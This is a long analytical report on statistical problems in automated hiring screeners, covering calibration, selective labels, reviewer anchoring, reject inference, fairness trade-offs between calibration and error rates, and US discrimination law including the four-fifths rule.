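An employer should fit its correction to people who applied before a certain date, then keep the correction, model version, prompt and cutoff unchanged while testing them on people who applied later. Alidaee and colleagues instead held out workers at random, which can't show whether a pattern lasts. Their models would be worth testing on later applicants because almost all of the models' success came from complicated patterns, which may be the first to change. A simple logistic regression on the same answers had AUCs of only 0.53 to 0.58.

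The corrected scores should at least be more accurate than giving every candidate the job's base rate. In a pool where 3% succeed, that base-rate forecast has a Brier score of 0.029 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for giving everyone a 50% chance. A screener's Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without the base-rate score for the same pool.

A *calibration plot* shows where the screener's probabilities are too high or too low. It groups predictions into bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of cases that turned out positive, as scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* explains. If the screener is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Each job needs its own plot, because errors for different jobs can cancel out. Suppose two jobs have the same number of applicants and true rates of 2% and 8%. A screener that predicts 5% for both looks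 perfectly calibrated if the employer combines them.

Rare successes make these plots noisy. In a bin of 100 applicants with an average prediction of 3%, chance could produce anywhere from zero to seven successes even if the predictions are accurate. Making each bin large enough to expect about ten successes reduces the noise. Few single jobs will fill even three such bins, so for jobs with few applicants the employer can compare the total predicted and actual successes, and use the full plots only for groups of similar jobs.

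An employer can use the same comparison to decide when to refit. Suppose the screener predicts 40 successes among each month's 1,000 applicants. If its probabilities are right, the actual number will fall between 28 and 52 about 95% of the time. But an employer that refits whenever a month falls outside that range has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Widening the range to 21 to 59 cuts this to about 3%, and the employer would still have a better than even chance each month of detecting that the success rate had halved.

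Because outcomes can take months to arrive, the employer should also track the share of applicants who pass. Polished letters nearly doubled that share in the earlier example. The employer should retest the screener whenever the model version, prompt or batch size changes, regardless of the pass rate or outcomes so far.

The plot also helps the employer choose a correction. If all the points lie on the same side of the diagonal, a new intercept may be enough. If high predictions are too high and low ones too low, the slope needs to change. If applicants with higher scores no longer succeed more often, recalibration won't help, and the employer needs a retrained model or different evidence about the applicants.

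## What goes wrong when past hiring decisions become the target?

Every correction in the previous section relies on recorded outcomes, but an employer learns how well people work only by hiring them. Outcomes that exist only for the applicants who were hired are called *selective labels*. If the employer wrongly rejects a certain type of applicant, its records will never contain the successes that would reveal the mistake, and a screener trained on those records will probably repeat it.

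### The missing outcomes

Suppose 1,000 people apply. Recruiters let through 100 applicants who have a relevant degree, choosing among them no better than chance, and none of the self-taught applicants:

| | Applicants with a degree | Self-taught applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 600 | 400 |
| Would succeed if let through | 60 (10%) | 60 (15%) |
| Let through | 100 | 0 |
| Successes on record | 10 | 0 |
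| Success rate among those let through | 10% | unknown |
| Success rate if rejections count as failures | 1.7% | 0% |

The self-taught applicants are the better choice, but the employer can't learn this from its records, however many years they cover. Counting rejections as failures makes this worse, because it treats missing evidence as evidence against the people rejected. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) describes this practice in health care, where a patient who never had a test may be recorded as healthy. Li and colleagues report that hiring algorithms also often do this, treating everyone who got no interview as someone the firm wouldn't have hired.

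The standard example comes from courts. As Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Selective Labels Problem*, we learn whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge grants bail. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), which also names hiring as a case, gives a formal version:

Y = Y* if D = 1, and Y is missing if D = 0

Y* is the true outcome, Y is what the records contain, and D is the decision (1 means "let through"). The decision depends on recorded features, X, and on anything else the decision-maker noticed, U. Comparing applicants with identical records doesn't solve the problem, because they can still differ in U. A recruiter may have let one of two such applicants through because of a portfolio that isn't in the database, and that person may do better than the other would have.

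*Contraction*, Lakkaraju and colleagues' method for comparing a model with human decision-makers, relies on some people being more lenient than others. Suppose an employer randomly assigns 1,000 applications to each of two recruiters, and the lenient one interviews 80 people while the strict one interviews 40. Because the employer knows how all 80 did, it can drop the 40 with the lowest model scores and compare the success rate of the remaining 40 with that of the strict recruiter's 40. But the comparison doesn't test the model on applicants whom even the lenient recruiter rejected. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that people who are easy to reject never enter the labelled data, so a model can judge them only by extrapolating from others.

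### Copying recruiters or predicting good work

An employer can avoid missing labels by training its screener to predict the recruiters' decisions, which exist for every applicant. But such a screener can score well and still be useless. At the Fortune 500 company that Li and colleagues studied, a model trained to predict who would get an interview had an AUC of 0.77, while a model trained to predict which interviewees the company would hire had an AUC of only 0.64. An employer comparing those two numbers would choose the first model, even though its AUC measures only how well it predicts the recruiters' decisions.

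Li and colleagues compared a model of recruiters' choices with a model of who was hired. Among people who got an interview, the recruiter model's scores were almost unrelated to hiring, and those with higher scores were slightly less likely to be hired. When the researchers used each model to pick a share of the interviewees, the company had hired 17% to 20% of those picked only by the hiring model and 5% to 8% of those picked only by the recruiter model.

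Being hired isn't the same as doing good work. Of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, only 296 had performance ratings, and they were a highly selected group. Among them, the people recruiters would have favoured were, if anything, less likely to get a top rating. Scores from the hiring models had a weak positive relationship with ratings or none. This is too little data to say much about performance, but it doesn't support the idea that recruiters were passing over easy hires to find better workers.

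The same caution applies to RecruitBench, where the outcome label was whether a candidate reached an interview. A prompt that raises the AUC on RecruitBench may have made the model better at finding good engineers, or only better at imitating a particular manager's choices.

### A coding test that predicted admission but not ratings

MATS has an unusual chance to compare the two targets, because mentors rate its fellows after working with them. In three earlier cohorts, applicants took the same commercial coding test, from CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports how well the score predicted admission and how it correlated with mentors' later ratings:

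| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with ratings | Fellows with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

MATS concludes that the test selects for something reviewers value but that doesn't lead to better work, and recommends dropping it or giving it less weight. The AUCs are less informative than they look because reviewers in these cohorts probably saw the scores, so the test partly caused the admissions it predicted. MATS also recorded a score of zero for anyone caught cheating, which would raise the AUC if cheaters were rejected.

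By a standard approximation, the three correlations average about −0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to +0.05, so a strong positive relationship among fellows is unlikely. The test could still be useful among applicants in general, because the fellows had all passed a selection process, which can make a score look less predictive than it is. This effect, called *range restriction*, can also apply to MATS's rubric score.

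Selection also weakens the correlation between coding scores and later performance among fellows, because someone who gets in with a mediocre coding score usually has another strength, such as good publications, that helps them later. Suppose MATS's overall judgment of applicants has a correlation of 0.45 with their later performance and weights the coding test correctly. With normally distributed scores and cohort 9.0's figures (117 of 924 applicants admitted and an AUC of 0.78), the test would have a correlation of about 0.24 with performance among all applicants, but only about 0.06 among fellows. A sample of 71 fellows is too small to distinguish 0.06 from the 0.02 that MATS observed.

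In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for "mission alignment" (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14), which fits this explanation. A process that admits weaker coders for their commitment to AI safety would produce this pattern, while being good at coding presumably doesn't make people less committed. The strong coders who applied may also have cared less about safety to begin with.

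MATS calls the finding robust because it appeared in three cohorts, but each cohort was selected in a similar way, so selection could have caused the same bias in all three. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* warns of "severe range restriction" among the 87 applicants who took the work test described earlier, where the coding score had a correlation of 0.15 with the result. The analysis of mentors' ratings doesn't correct for range restriction.

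The ratings may also be too crude to reflect coding skill. Mentors rated fellows on four qualities, but a single factor accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, where a mentor's overall impression of a fellow influences every rating. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, all the available application features together account for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. Even those figures are probably too high, since each comes from fitting several features to between 55 and 67 people.

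So MATS has good reason not to use the coding score to choose between otherwise strong finalists. It has much weaker reason to think the test would fail as an early filter, because the data include very few of the people such a filter would remove.

### Amazon's abandoned tool

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) is the original Reuters report on the best-known failure of a hiring algorithm. It is less specific than later descriptions, which often say the model learned from biased hiring decisions. The report relied on five people familiar with the project, who spoke anonymously. The tool, which Amazon began building in 2014, rated candidates from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh made 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

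Amazon's models learned from résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015, the company realised that the ratings for technical jobs weren't gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but couldn't be sure they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. It disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

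Dastin doesn't say what the models were trained to predict. If the label was "hired", past hiring decisions were the target. If the models instead scored résumés by their similarity to those Amazon usually received, a mostly male applicant pool would be enough to produce the bias, even if Amazon's recruiters had been fair.

Dastin's sources also said that the tool often recommended unqualified people and that its results were almost random by the time Amazon shut the project down, so removing the gender bias wouldn't have made it a good screener. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but didn't dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations.

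### Estimates that keep falling

Selective labels become more harmful when an employer keeps updating its screener. Suppose 400 people of one type apply each year, and 10% of them would succeed. The screener can't tell them apart, so the employer lets through five people for every success it expects. It then estimates next year's rate by dividing observed successes by all 400 applicants:

| Year | Estimated rate | Let through | Observed successes |
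|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| 2 | 5% | 100 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 50 | 5 |

The estimate halves every year although the applicants never change. With a lower estimate, fewer people get through, so the record contains fewer successes and the next estimate is lower again.

Here the employer can stop the fall by dividing successes by the number of applicants let through, which gives 10% every year. But when a screener can tell applicants apart, that rate is higher than the base rate for the whole pool. In the first section's pool of 1,000, that rate would be 13.6%, while the true base rate is 5%. Dividing the 45 observed successes by all 1,000 applicants gives 4.5%, which is close because that screener misses few good applicants. If its recall were 39%, the same method would give about 2%.

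Bad luck can also make an error permanent. If an employer lets through 20 people of a type with a 10% success rate, there is a 12% chance that none of them succeeds. An employer that then stops considering the type will never discover its mistake. If luck makes a type look too good, the employer keeps letting those people through, and their results correct the estimate. Over time, the errors that remain are therefore mostly underestimates.

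Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining only on accepted cases can take a model as far from the right answer as its design allows, even if the population never changes. In hiring terms, their example has two types of applicant, one making up 90% of the pool and the other 10%, and every applicant would succeed. A model trained on everybody would treat the two types alike. But if the first model slightly prefers the rarer type and accepts only those people, the retraining data contains only successes from that type, and retraining pushes the model's preference to the maximum.

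The example is deliberately extreme. Its model has a single adjustable number, so it can rate one type higher only by rating the other lower. Real models are more flexible. The proof shows that retraining on accepted cases is not guaranteed to be safe in general, but it doesn't show how often such retraining goes badly wrong in hiring.

### Reviewers who have seen the verdict

Human reviewers can overrule the screener and create their own labels, but those labels are independent of the screener only if the reviewers decide before seeing its output.

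Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how much such advice matters. They had 528 people complete 1,526 screening tasks, each with four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. The main candidates were white men and either Black, Asian or Hispanic men, with work histories that other people had judged to be about equally good. Some tasks came with no advice, and others with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

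With no advice or neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the advice favoured either group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Prior experience with hiring made no clear difference. Some participants followed biased advice even when they thought it was poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand led participants to select candidates who didn't fit common stereotypes 13% more often.

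Recruiters would probably follow a screener less closely than the participants in this experiment did. The candidates were equally qualified, so participants had little other basis for choosing, and following the advice never meant rejecting a stronger applicant. People may resist the advice more when one applicant is clearly better. But many real decisions near a cutoff are between similar applicants, and a screener is most likely to sway those.

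Even a small influence on reviewers can make a useless screener look good. Suppose a model labels 500 of 1,000 applicants "advance" at random, and reviewers working alone would approve 10% of each half. If seeing the labels leads them to approve 14% of the "advance" half and 6% of the other, the model will appear to have an AUC of 0.61 when measured against their approvals, about what GPT-5.2 achieved with the plain prompt on RecruitBench. If a screener favors a certain writing style, an employer that retrains it on approvals influenced by its labels will strengthen that preference, and the reviewers will appear to share it.

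Labels contaminated in this way may be widespread. In a survey that Wilson cites in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject anyone without human review. The researchers argue in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, published by Brookings, that rules requiring a human in the loop don't adequately address the problem.

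The simplest remedy is *blind double review*, in which two people judge each application without seeing the model's verdict or each other's. Their decisions give the employer labels that the model hasn't influenced, and their disagreements show how closely any model could match them. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the bias disappeared when participants had no advice, which supports hiding the verdict, although they didn't test double review.

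Blind review need not take long. Li and colleagues cite a median of 31 seconds per résumé for recruiters of software engineers. At that speed, two blind reviews of 200 applications take less than three and a half hours, and an employer could save time by reviewing only a random sample. But blind review only makes the human decisions independent. At the company Li and colleagues studied, recruiters' preferences barely predicted who would be hired, and agreement between two recruiters would presumably have been no more predictive.

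### Letting some rejected applicants through

To learn about rejected applicants directly, an employer can let a few of them through at random. Li and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of what this would take. For each opening, the company they studied received about 200 applications, rejected 190 on the résumé, interviewed ten people and hired one.

The company could find out whether its résumé screen adds nothing by also interviewing two of those 190 at random for each opening, which would mean 20% more interviews. After 25 openings, it would have 50 outcomes. If rejected applicants were just as employable as the people it normally interviewed, it would expect to hire about five of the 50, and the chance of hiring none would be only 0.5%.

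Smaller errors take many more interviews to find. If only 1% of rejected applicants were worth hiring, the employer would still miss about two good people for each one it hired, because it rejects so many. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, it would need to interview about 300 rejected applicants at random, as many interviews as it normally does for 30 openings. It can improve its odds by sampling more heavily from certain groups, such as people just below the cutoff or types of applicants it has rarely let through, as long as it records each person's chance of selection. When it later uses the results to recalibrate scores, it has to weight each one by the inverse of that chance. For example, if it audits two of 190 rejected applicants, chosen at random with equal chances, each result counts for 95 people.

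Interviewers shouldn't know which candidates came from the audit, or they may mark those candidates down. The audit also measures only how candidates do at the next stage. To learn how rejected applicants would perform in the job, the employer would have to hire some people who did badly in interviews, which few employers would accept.

Instead of choosing at random, an employer can favour applicants about whom it is most uncertain. Li and colleagues tested this approach with an *exploration bonus*:

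score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty bonus

The bonus is larger for people whose combination of education, experience and other features is unusual in the training data. It shrinks as the model collects results for similar people. For comparison, Li and colleagues also built an ordinary supervised model, which used only the predicted chance. Both started from applications before 2018, of which 2,617 had led to interviews, and then selected from 39,947 later ones, updating after every 100 applicants. These are the results for the later period:

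| | Recruiters | Supervised model | Model with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of selected applicants hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |

Both models seem to have done far better than the recruiters. The bonus led to a much more diverse group but lowered the hiring rate by about five percentage points. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the model with the bonus, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and the hiring rate fell slightly. The next section covers whether an employer may legally use those traits.

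Li and colleagues reconstructed these results from old records rather than running a live trial. Many applicants the models selected had never been interviewed, so the researchers estimated their hiring rate from similar applicants who had. For the same reason, the models could learn only from applicants the recruiters had also chosen. The real data don't show that exploration led to better hires, since the two models' estimated hiring rates were about the same by the end of the period.

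Exploration showed its clearest benefit in a simulation in which Li and colleagues gradually raised the hiring rate of Black applicants during 2018 until all of them would have been hired. The model with the exploration bonus adjusted quickly, while the supervised model, which rarely selected Black applicants, took much longer. Exploration is therefore probably most useful to an employer whose applicants are changing or whose records cover few kinds of people.

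A language model doesn't come with this kind of uncertainty measure, so an employer would have to extract features from each application and calculate the bonus separately. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) instead describes a prototype with a mode that recruiters can switch on to reorder the main list based partly on uncertainty, which brings up different candidates. The mode also adds a second list of candidates whose assessments are especially uncertain, and recruiters can adjust how many of them to see.

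### Guessing what would have happened

Lenders face the same gap, because they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. Their methods for filling it are called *reject inference*. A lender might train a model on accepted applicants, use it to predict whether rejected ones would have repaid, and retrain on both groups. Or it might assume that rejected applicants would have defaulted at, say, twice the rate of similar people it accepted. Neither method adds any information about the rejected applicants, because the first mostly repeats the model's existing predictions and the second relies on a guessed multiplier.

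An exact answer requires strong assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that accepted and rejected people with the same recorded features have the same chance of success (*missing at random*), and that people with any given set of features have some chance of being accepted (*overlap*). An employer can use its records to check overlap but not missing at random, because the records don't show whether rejected people would have succeeded.

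Human and automated screening tend to violate different assumptions. A recruiter may respond to things the database doesn't contain, so outcomes aren't missing at random. An automated screener with a fixed cutoff avoids that problem if nobody overrides it, because it uses only the recorded application. But it rejects everyone below the cutoff, so there is no overlap between accepted and rejected applications.

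Li and colleagues' estimated hiring rates of 27% and 32% also depend on these assumptions, but the researchers had better support for them than most employers could offer. The recruiters in their study worked from standardised fields and never met the applicants, so they had little information that was missing from the records. The comparison of strict and lenient recruiters described earlier gave no sign that recruiters had used such information to spot good applicants. Every applicant the models selected also had some estimated chance of being chosen for an interview by a recruiter.

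Without such support, the employer can only give a range for the success rate. In the example at the start of this section, 10 of the 100 degree holders who were let through succeeded, and nothing is known about the other 500, so the success rate for all 600 could be anywhere from 1.7% to 85%. If the employer assumes that those 500 are at least half as likely to succeed as the 100, and no more likely, the range narrows to between 5.8% and 10%. The employer has no observed success rate on which to base a similar assumption about the self-taught applicants.

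Valdrighi and colleagues build this kind of range into training. For each rejected person, the employer supplies a lowest and highest plausible chance of success, and the model trains against a near-worst case within those limits. In a lending simulation, this worked nearly as well as training with every outcome known. Their guarantee weakens as the share of people rejected rises and as the ranges widen, so it would offer little to an employer that rejects 95% of applicants and knows nothing about them. A random audit can narrow the ranges. If none of 50 audited people succeeds, the average success rate among rejected people is probably below about 7%, though some types of rejected applicant could still do much better.

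## May an employer use base rates that differ by group?

In the United States, an employer may not raise or lower an applicant's score because of race, sex, religion or national origin, even if its records show that one group succeeds more often. The statistical argument for doing so is also weaker than it looks. But ignoring group membership isn't enough, because a screener that isn't given names can still pass one group far more often than another.

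### The same evidence, two scores

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and the screener passes 90% of qualified applicants and 30% of unqualified ones in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 50 |
| Qualified applicants passed | 90 | 45 |
| Unqualified applicants passed | 270 | 285 |
| Share of passed applicants who are qualified | 25% | 13.6% |
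| Score for passing, with one shared prior | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| Score for passing, with separate priors | 25% | 13.6% |

The shared prior makes the score too low for group A and too high for group B, while separate priors make both scores accurate. But if the employer interviews everyone with at least a 15% chance of being qualified, then with separate priors it interviews everyone who passes in group A and nobody who passes in group B, even though their evidence is identical. An applicant from group A needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 to reach 15%, and one from group B needs about 3.4.

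Few employers could estimate the gap between two groups' base rates well. If 8 of 100 applicants from one group succeed and 4 of 100 from the other, the true gap could plausibly be from about 11 percentage points in the first group's favour to 3 in the second's.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

A screener can err by rejecting qualified applicants or by passing unqualified ones. In the table, both error rates are the same for the two groups. With separate priors, the scores are also calibrated within each group, but qualified applicants then have an average score of 22.7% in group A and 12.3% in group B.

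Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. Call the base rate p, the average score of qualified applicants x, and the average score of unqualified applicants y. Calibrated scores must average p over the whole group, so

p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, which rearranges to y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p)

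If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so the base rates must be the same too. The one exception is perfect prediction, where x is 1 and y is 0.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, derived a related result for yes-or-no verdicts:

share of unqualified applicants passed = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

A screener with a precision of 25% and a recall of 90% passes 30% of unqualified applicants at group A's base rate and 14.2% at group B's. To pass 30% of group B's unqualified applicants at the same precision, it would need a recall of 190%, which is impossible. When base rates differ, a screener can have the same precision, recall and share of unqualified applicants passed in both groups only if it never passes anyone unqualified.

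Neither result depends on the type of model, so a better prompt can't remove the conflict. The conflict is small when the groups' base rates are close, and it disappears as predictions approach perfect accuracy. No résumé screener in the studies above is close to that accurate.

### When the application already explains the gap

Using a separate prior for each group is the right correction only if qualified applicants in one group look like qualified applicants in the other, and likewise for unqualified applicants. This is the label-shift assumption, and it may well be false here.

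Suppose instead that the difference in base rates comes entirely from experience. Half of group A has relevant experience, and a quarter of group B does. Experienced applicants in either group succeed 20% of the time, and the others never do, so the base rates are still 10% and 5%. A model that reads the applications correctly gives every experienced applicant 20%. If the employer then adjusts these scores from the shared base rate of 7.5% to each group's own rate, experienced applicants from group A rise to 25.5% and those from group B fall to 14%. Both figures are wrong because the model's scores already account for experience, and the adjustment counts the groups' difference in experience a second time.

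A raw difference in success rates between groups isn't enough to justify separate priors, even on statistical grounds alone. The employer would have to show that applicants with the same score succeed at different rates depending on their group, which takes far more data.

### What the recorded rates measure

Even a large, precisely measured gap in base rates may reflect recruiters' behavior more than applicants' qualifications. Suppose 10% of each group would get an interview under equal treatment, but recruiters respond to Black applicants 32% less often, as in the experiments that Wang and colleagues cite. The recorded interview rates will then be 10% for White applicants and 6.8% for Black applicants. If the employer uses these rates as separate priors, an applicant whose evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3 will get a score of 25% if White and 18% if Black. A calibration check would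 not detect the problem, because it compares the scores with the same recruiters' decisions.

Bias can also push a group's recorded rate up. If a firm hires only outstanding people from one group and average people from another, the first group will have the better performance record, whatever the two groups of applicants were like. If a group's rate is too low, the employer lets fewer of its members through, so later outcomes may never correct the rate.

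### Blind scores, equal errors or equal selection

*Group-blind scoring* gives identical applications identical scores. Applicants can understand it, and it doesn't penalise anyone for their group's average. Its scores may be miscalibrated within groups, as in the first example. In the second example they are calibrated, but the error rates differ. Passing everyone with experience lets through 44% of unqualified applicants in group A and 21% in group B.

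People who favour *equal error rates* usually care most that qualified applicants have the same chance of passing whatever their group. Checking this requires knowing who was qualified. When the labels are past decisions, equal error rates only show that the screener copies those decisions equally well for each group. Outcomes for rejected applicants are also usually missing.

An employer can check for *equal selection rates* without outcome labels, which is an advantage when the labels are biased. But the employer can meet this standard by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other. In the experience example, passing half of each group means passing 250 people from group B who have no chance of succeeding.

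American employment offices once used something close to equal selection. They reported results on the General Aptitude Test Battery, a federal test for matching people to jobs, as percentiles within an applicant's own racial or ethnic group. A committee of the National Academies recommended continuing some form of score adjustment, for technical as well as social reasons. The technical case is serious, because if a test predicts job performance only moderately well and one group's average score is much lower, a shared cutoff rejects a larger share of that group's capable workers. Congress nevertheless banned adjusting scores by group in 1991.

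The 1991 ban on those adjustments, which raised the scores of groups with lower averages, also covers separate base rates, which would lower the scores of groups with lower recorded success.

### Group priors without names

A model can learn a group's base rate without knowing who belongs to the group, so removing names from applications doesn't prevent it. Suppose again that recorded success rates are 10% for group A and 5% for group B, and that one college has nothing to do with how well people work. If 80% of applicants from that college belong to group B, compared with 20% of other applicants, the recorded success rate will be 6% for applicants from the college and 9% for everyone else. A model trained on those records will rate applicants from the college lower, including those from group A. A postcode can have the same effect, as can a separate prior for referrals if employees mostly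 refer people like themselves.

A *name-swap audit* tests only whether the same résumé gets a different score under a different name. In *FAIRE*, Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) changed names or activities on real résumés from ten occupations to suggest a race or gender, then had five models from 2024 score them. GPT-4o gave résumés with Asian markers an average score of 4.44 and those with Native American markers 4.14. For the other four models, the highest- and lowest-scoring racial groups differed by at most 0.10.

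Llama 3.3 70B scored altered résumés 0.26 to 0.36 lower than the originals, so Wen and colleagues describe it as the most biased scorer. But the drop affected every group, including White candidates, so most of it probably came from the editing itself.

The models differed more when they ranked five résumés side by side, one for each race. GPT-4o mini, which was nearly neutral when scoring résumés, put Black candidates at an average rank of 1.7 and Native American candidates at 4.3, where 1 is best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked White candidates highest, at 2.0. But the five résumés in each set came from different people, so some of these gaps may reflect differences between the résumés rather than race.

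The AI Downside's *AI Is Screening Your CV — and It Has a Bias Problem* (2026) describes a better-known audit from 2024, in which Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan paired 554 real résumés with different names. It reports that the models preferred White-associated names 85% of the time, which refers to the share of statistical tests, not of individual comparisons. Those models measure how similar two texts are, whereas the instruction-tuned models that Wang and colleagues tested favoured Black candidates. An employer therefore has to audit the model and format it uses, and a clean result still won't rule out bias that works through colleges or postcodes.

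### What US law forbids

Section 703(l) of *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l)), the main federal statute on job discrimination, prohibits adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The section has no exception for adjustments that improve calibration.

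Arguing that a language model's reading of a résumé isn't a "test" probably wouldn't help an employer, because other parts of the statute forbid rejecting someone because of race or sex, or letting either be even one motivating factor in a decision. A prompt stating that men succeed twice as often as women would have the same problem as a formula that doubles men's prior odds.

In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that had required women to pay more into their pensions because women live longer on average. The difference was real, but the Court reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, and many women don't live longer than the average man.

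Section 703(l) doesn't list age, but a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, protects people aged 40 and over, so a lower prior for older applicants would also be hard to defend. The AI Downside reports that the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle with the EEOC after its software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60.

The exploration bonus that Li and colleagues tested raises a similar problem. The version that used race, ethnicity and gender to set the bonus would probably be unlawful, while the version without those traits carries much less legal risk.

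Title VII doesn't stop an employer from measuring results by group. An employer can compare several prompts or models, each of which treats every applicant by the same rules, and choose one that predicts well with a smaller gap between groups. The law is less settled on how far an employer may use group data while training a model to reduce that gap.

### Adverse impact and the four-fifths rule

A rule that never mentions a group can also be unlawful. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an appeals court had allowed a power company's diploma and test requirements because it found no discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court reversed because the requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and the company hadn't shown that they were related to job performance.

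Title VII now sets out this *disparate impact* claim in section 703(k). The applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer that shows this can still lose if it refuses to adopt a suitable alternative. To defend a screener, the employer would need evidence that its scores predict job performance, and most of the employers and programmes described in earlier sections had little or none.

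Regulators look for *adverse impact* by dividing a group's selection rate by the rate for the group selected most often. Under the *four-fifths rule*, they scrutinize a ratio below 0.8 if the difference is also statistically significant. The ratio is 0.92 in the first example above, where 33% of group B and 36% of group A pass. It is 0.5 in the second, where the employer would have to defend its reliance on experience.

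The ratio also depends on how lenient the screener is. Suppose two groups' scores follow normal curves with equal spread, and group B's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. The same cutoff for everyone gives:

| Share of group A passed | Share of group B passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83.7% | 0.93 |
| 30% | 20.5% | 0.68 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.52 |

A screener that passes nearly everyone will therefore almost always satisfy the rule. When an employer corrects an inflated prior and tightens the cutoff, adverse impact can appear even though the ranking of applicants hasn't changed. The employer should check the ratio at the new cutoff before using it.

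### Four million applications, one position at a time

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of adverse impact from deployed hiring algorithms, though it didn't involve language models. It used data from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games, on about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each client, pymetrics used game results to train a classifier to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. The classifiers recommended everyone who scored above 0.5, which was 58.2% of a position's applicants on average. A 0.5 cutoff for distinguishing employees from random people isn't necessarily related to the share of applicants who would do the job well.

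Pooled over all positions, the classifiers recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, so the vendor seems to pass. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, the picture changed:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
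| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations if rates there had been equal | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Pooling hides these gaps because a group may do badly at some positions and well at others. Gender gaps in different occupations cancelled out in a similar way in the study of model-written résumés. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, says that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions with adverse impact, but the 26% is a share of applications, not of applicants.

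Testing hundreds of positions will flag some by chance. Correcting for this lowered the share flagged from 17.6% to 10.62%. The true extent may be greater, because about 60% of applicants gave no race and the analysis left out positions with fewer than 30 who did. The researchers had no data on job performance, so they can't tell whether the classifiers were valid or whether a fairer alternative existed. The figures therefore justify an investigation but don't prove that any employer broke the law.

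Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model before using it. A model that treats groups equally in one set of people may not do so among applicants for a particular job, so a vendor's general audit can't replace the employer's own figures.

Applicants also tended to get the same answer from different employers. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In a separate experiment with 108 large US companies, rejections matched what would be expected from independent decisions. Employers that share a language model may also tend to give an applicant the same answer, because they share the model's implicit prior and associations, but these data can't show how strong that effect would be.

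### Enforcement in the United States

Federal agencies are retreating from disparate-impact cases. In 2025, Executive Order 14281 called the legal theory behind them into question. The Federal Trade Commission has since given up such cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on hiring practices. These are probably the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. Their basic principle is that a process with adverse impact is unlawful unless the employer has validated or otherwise justified it, according to the agencies' questions and answers in *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*.

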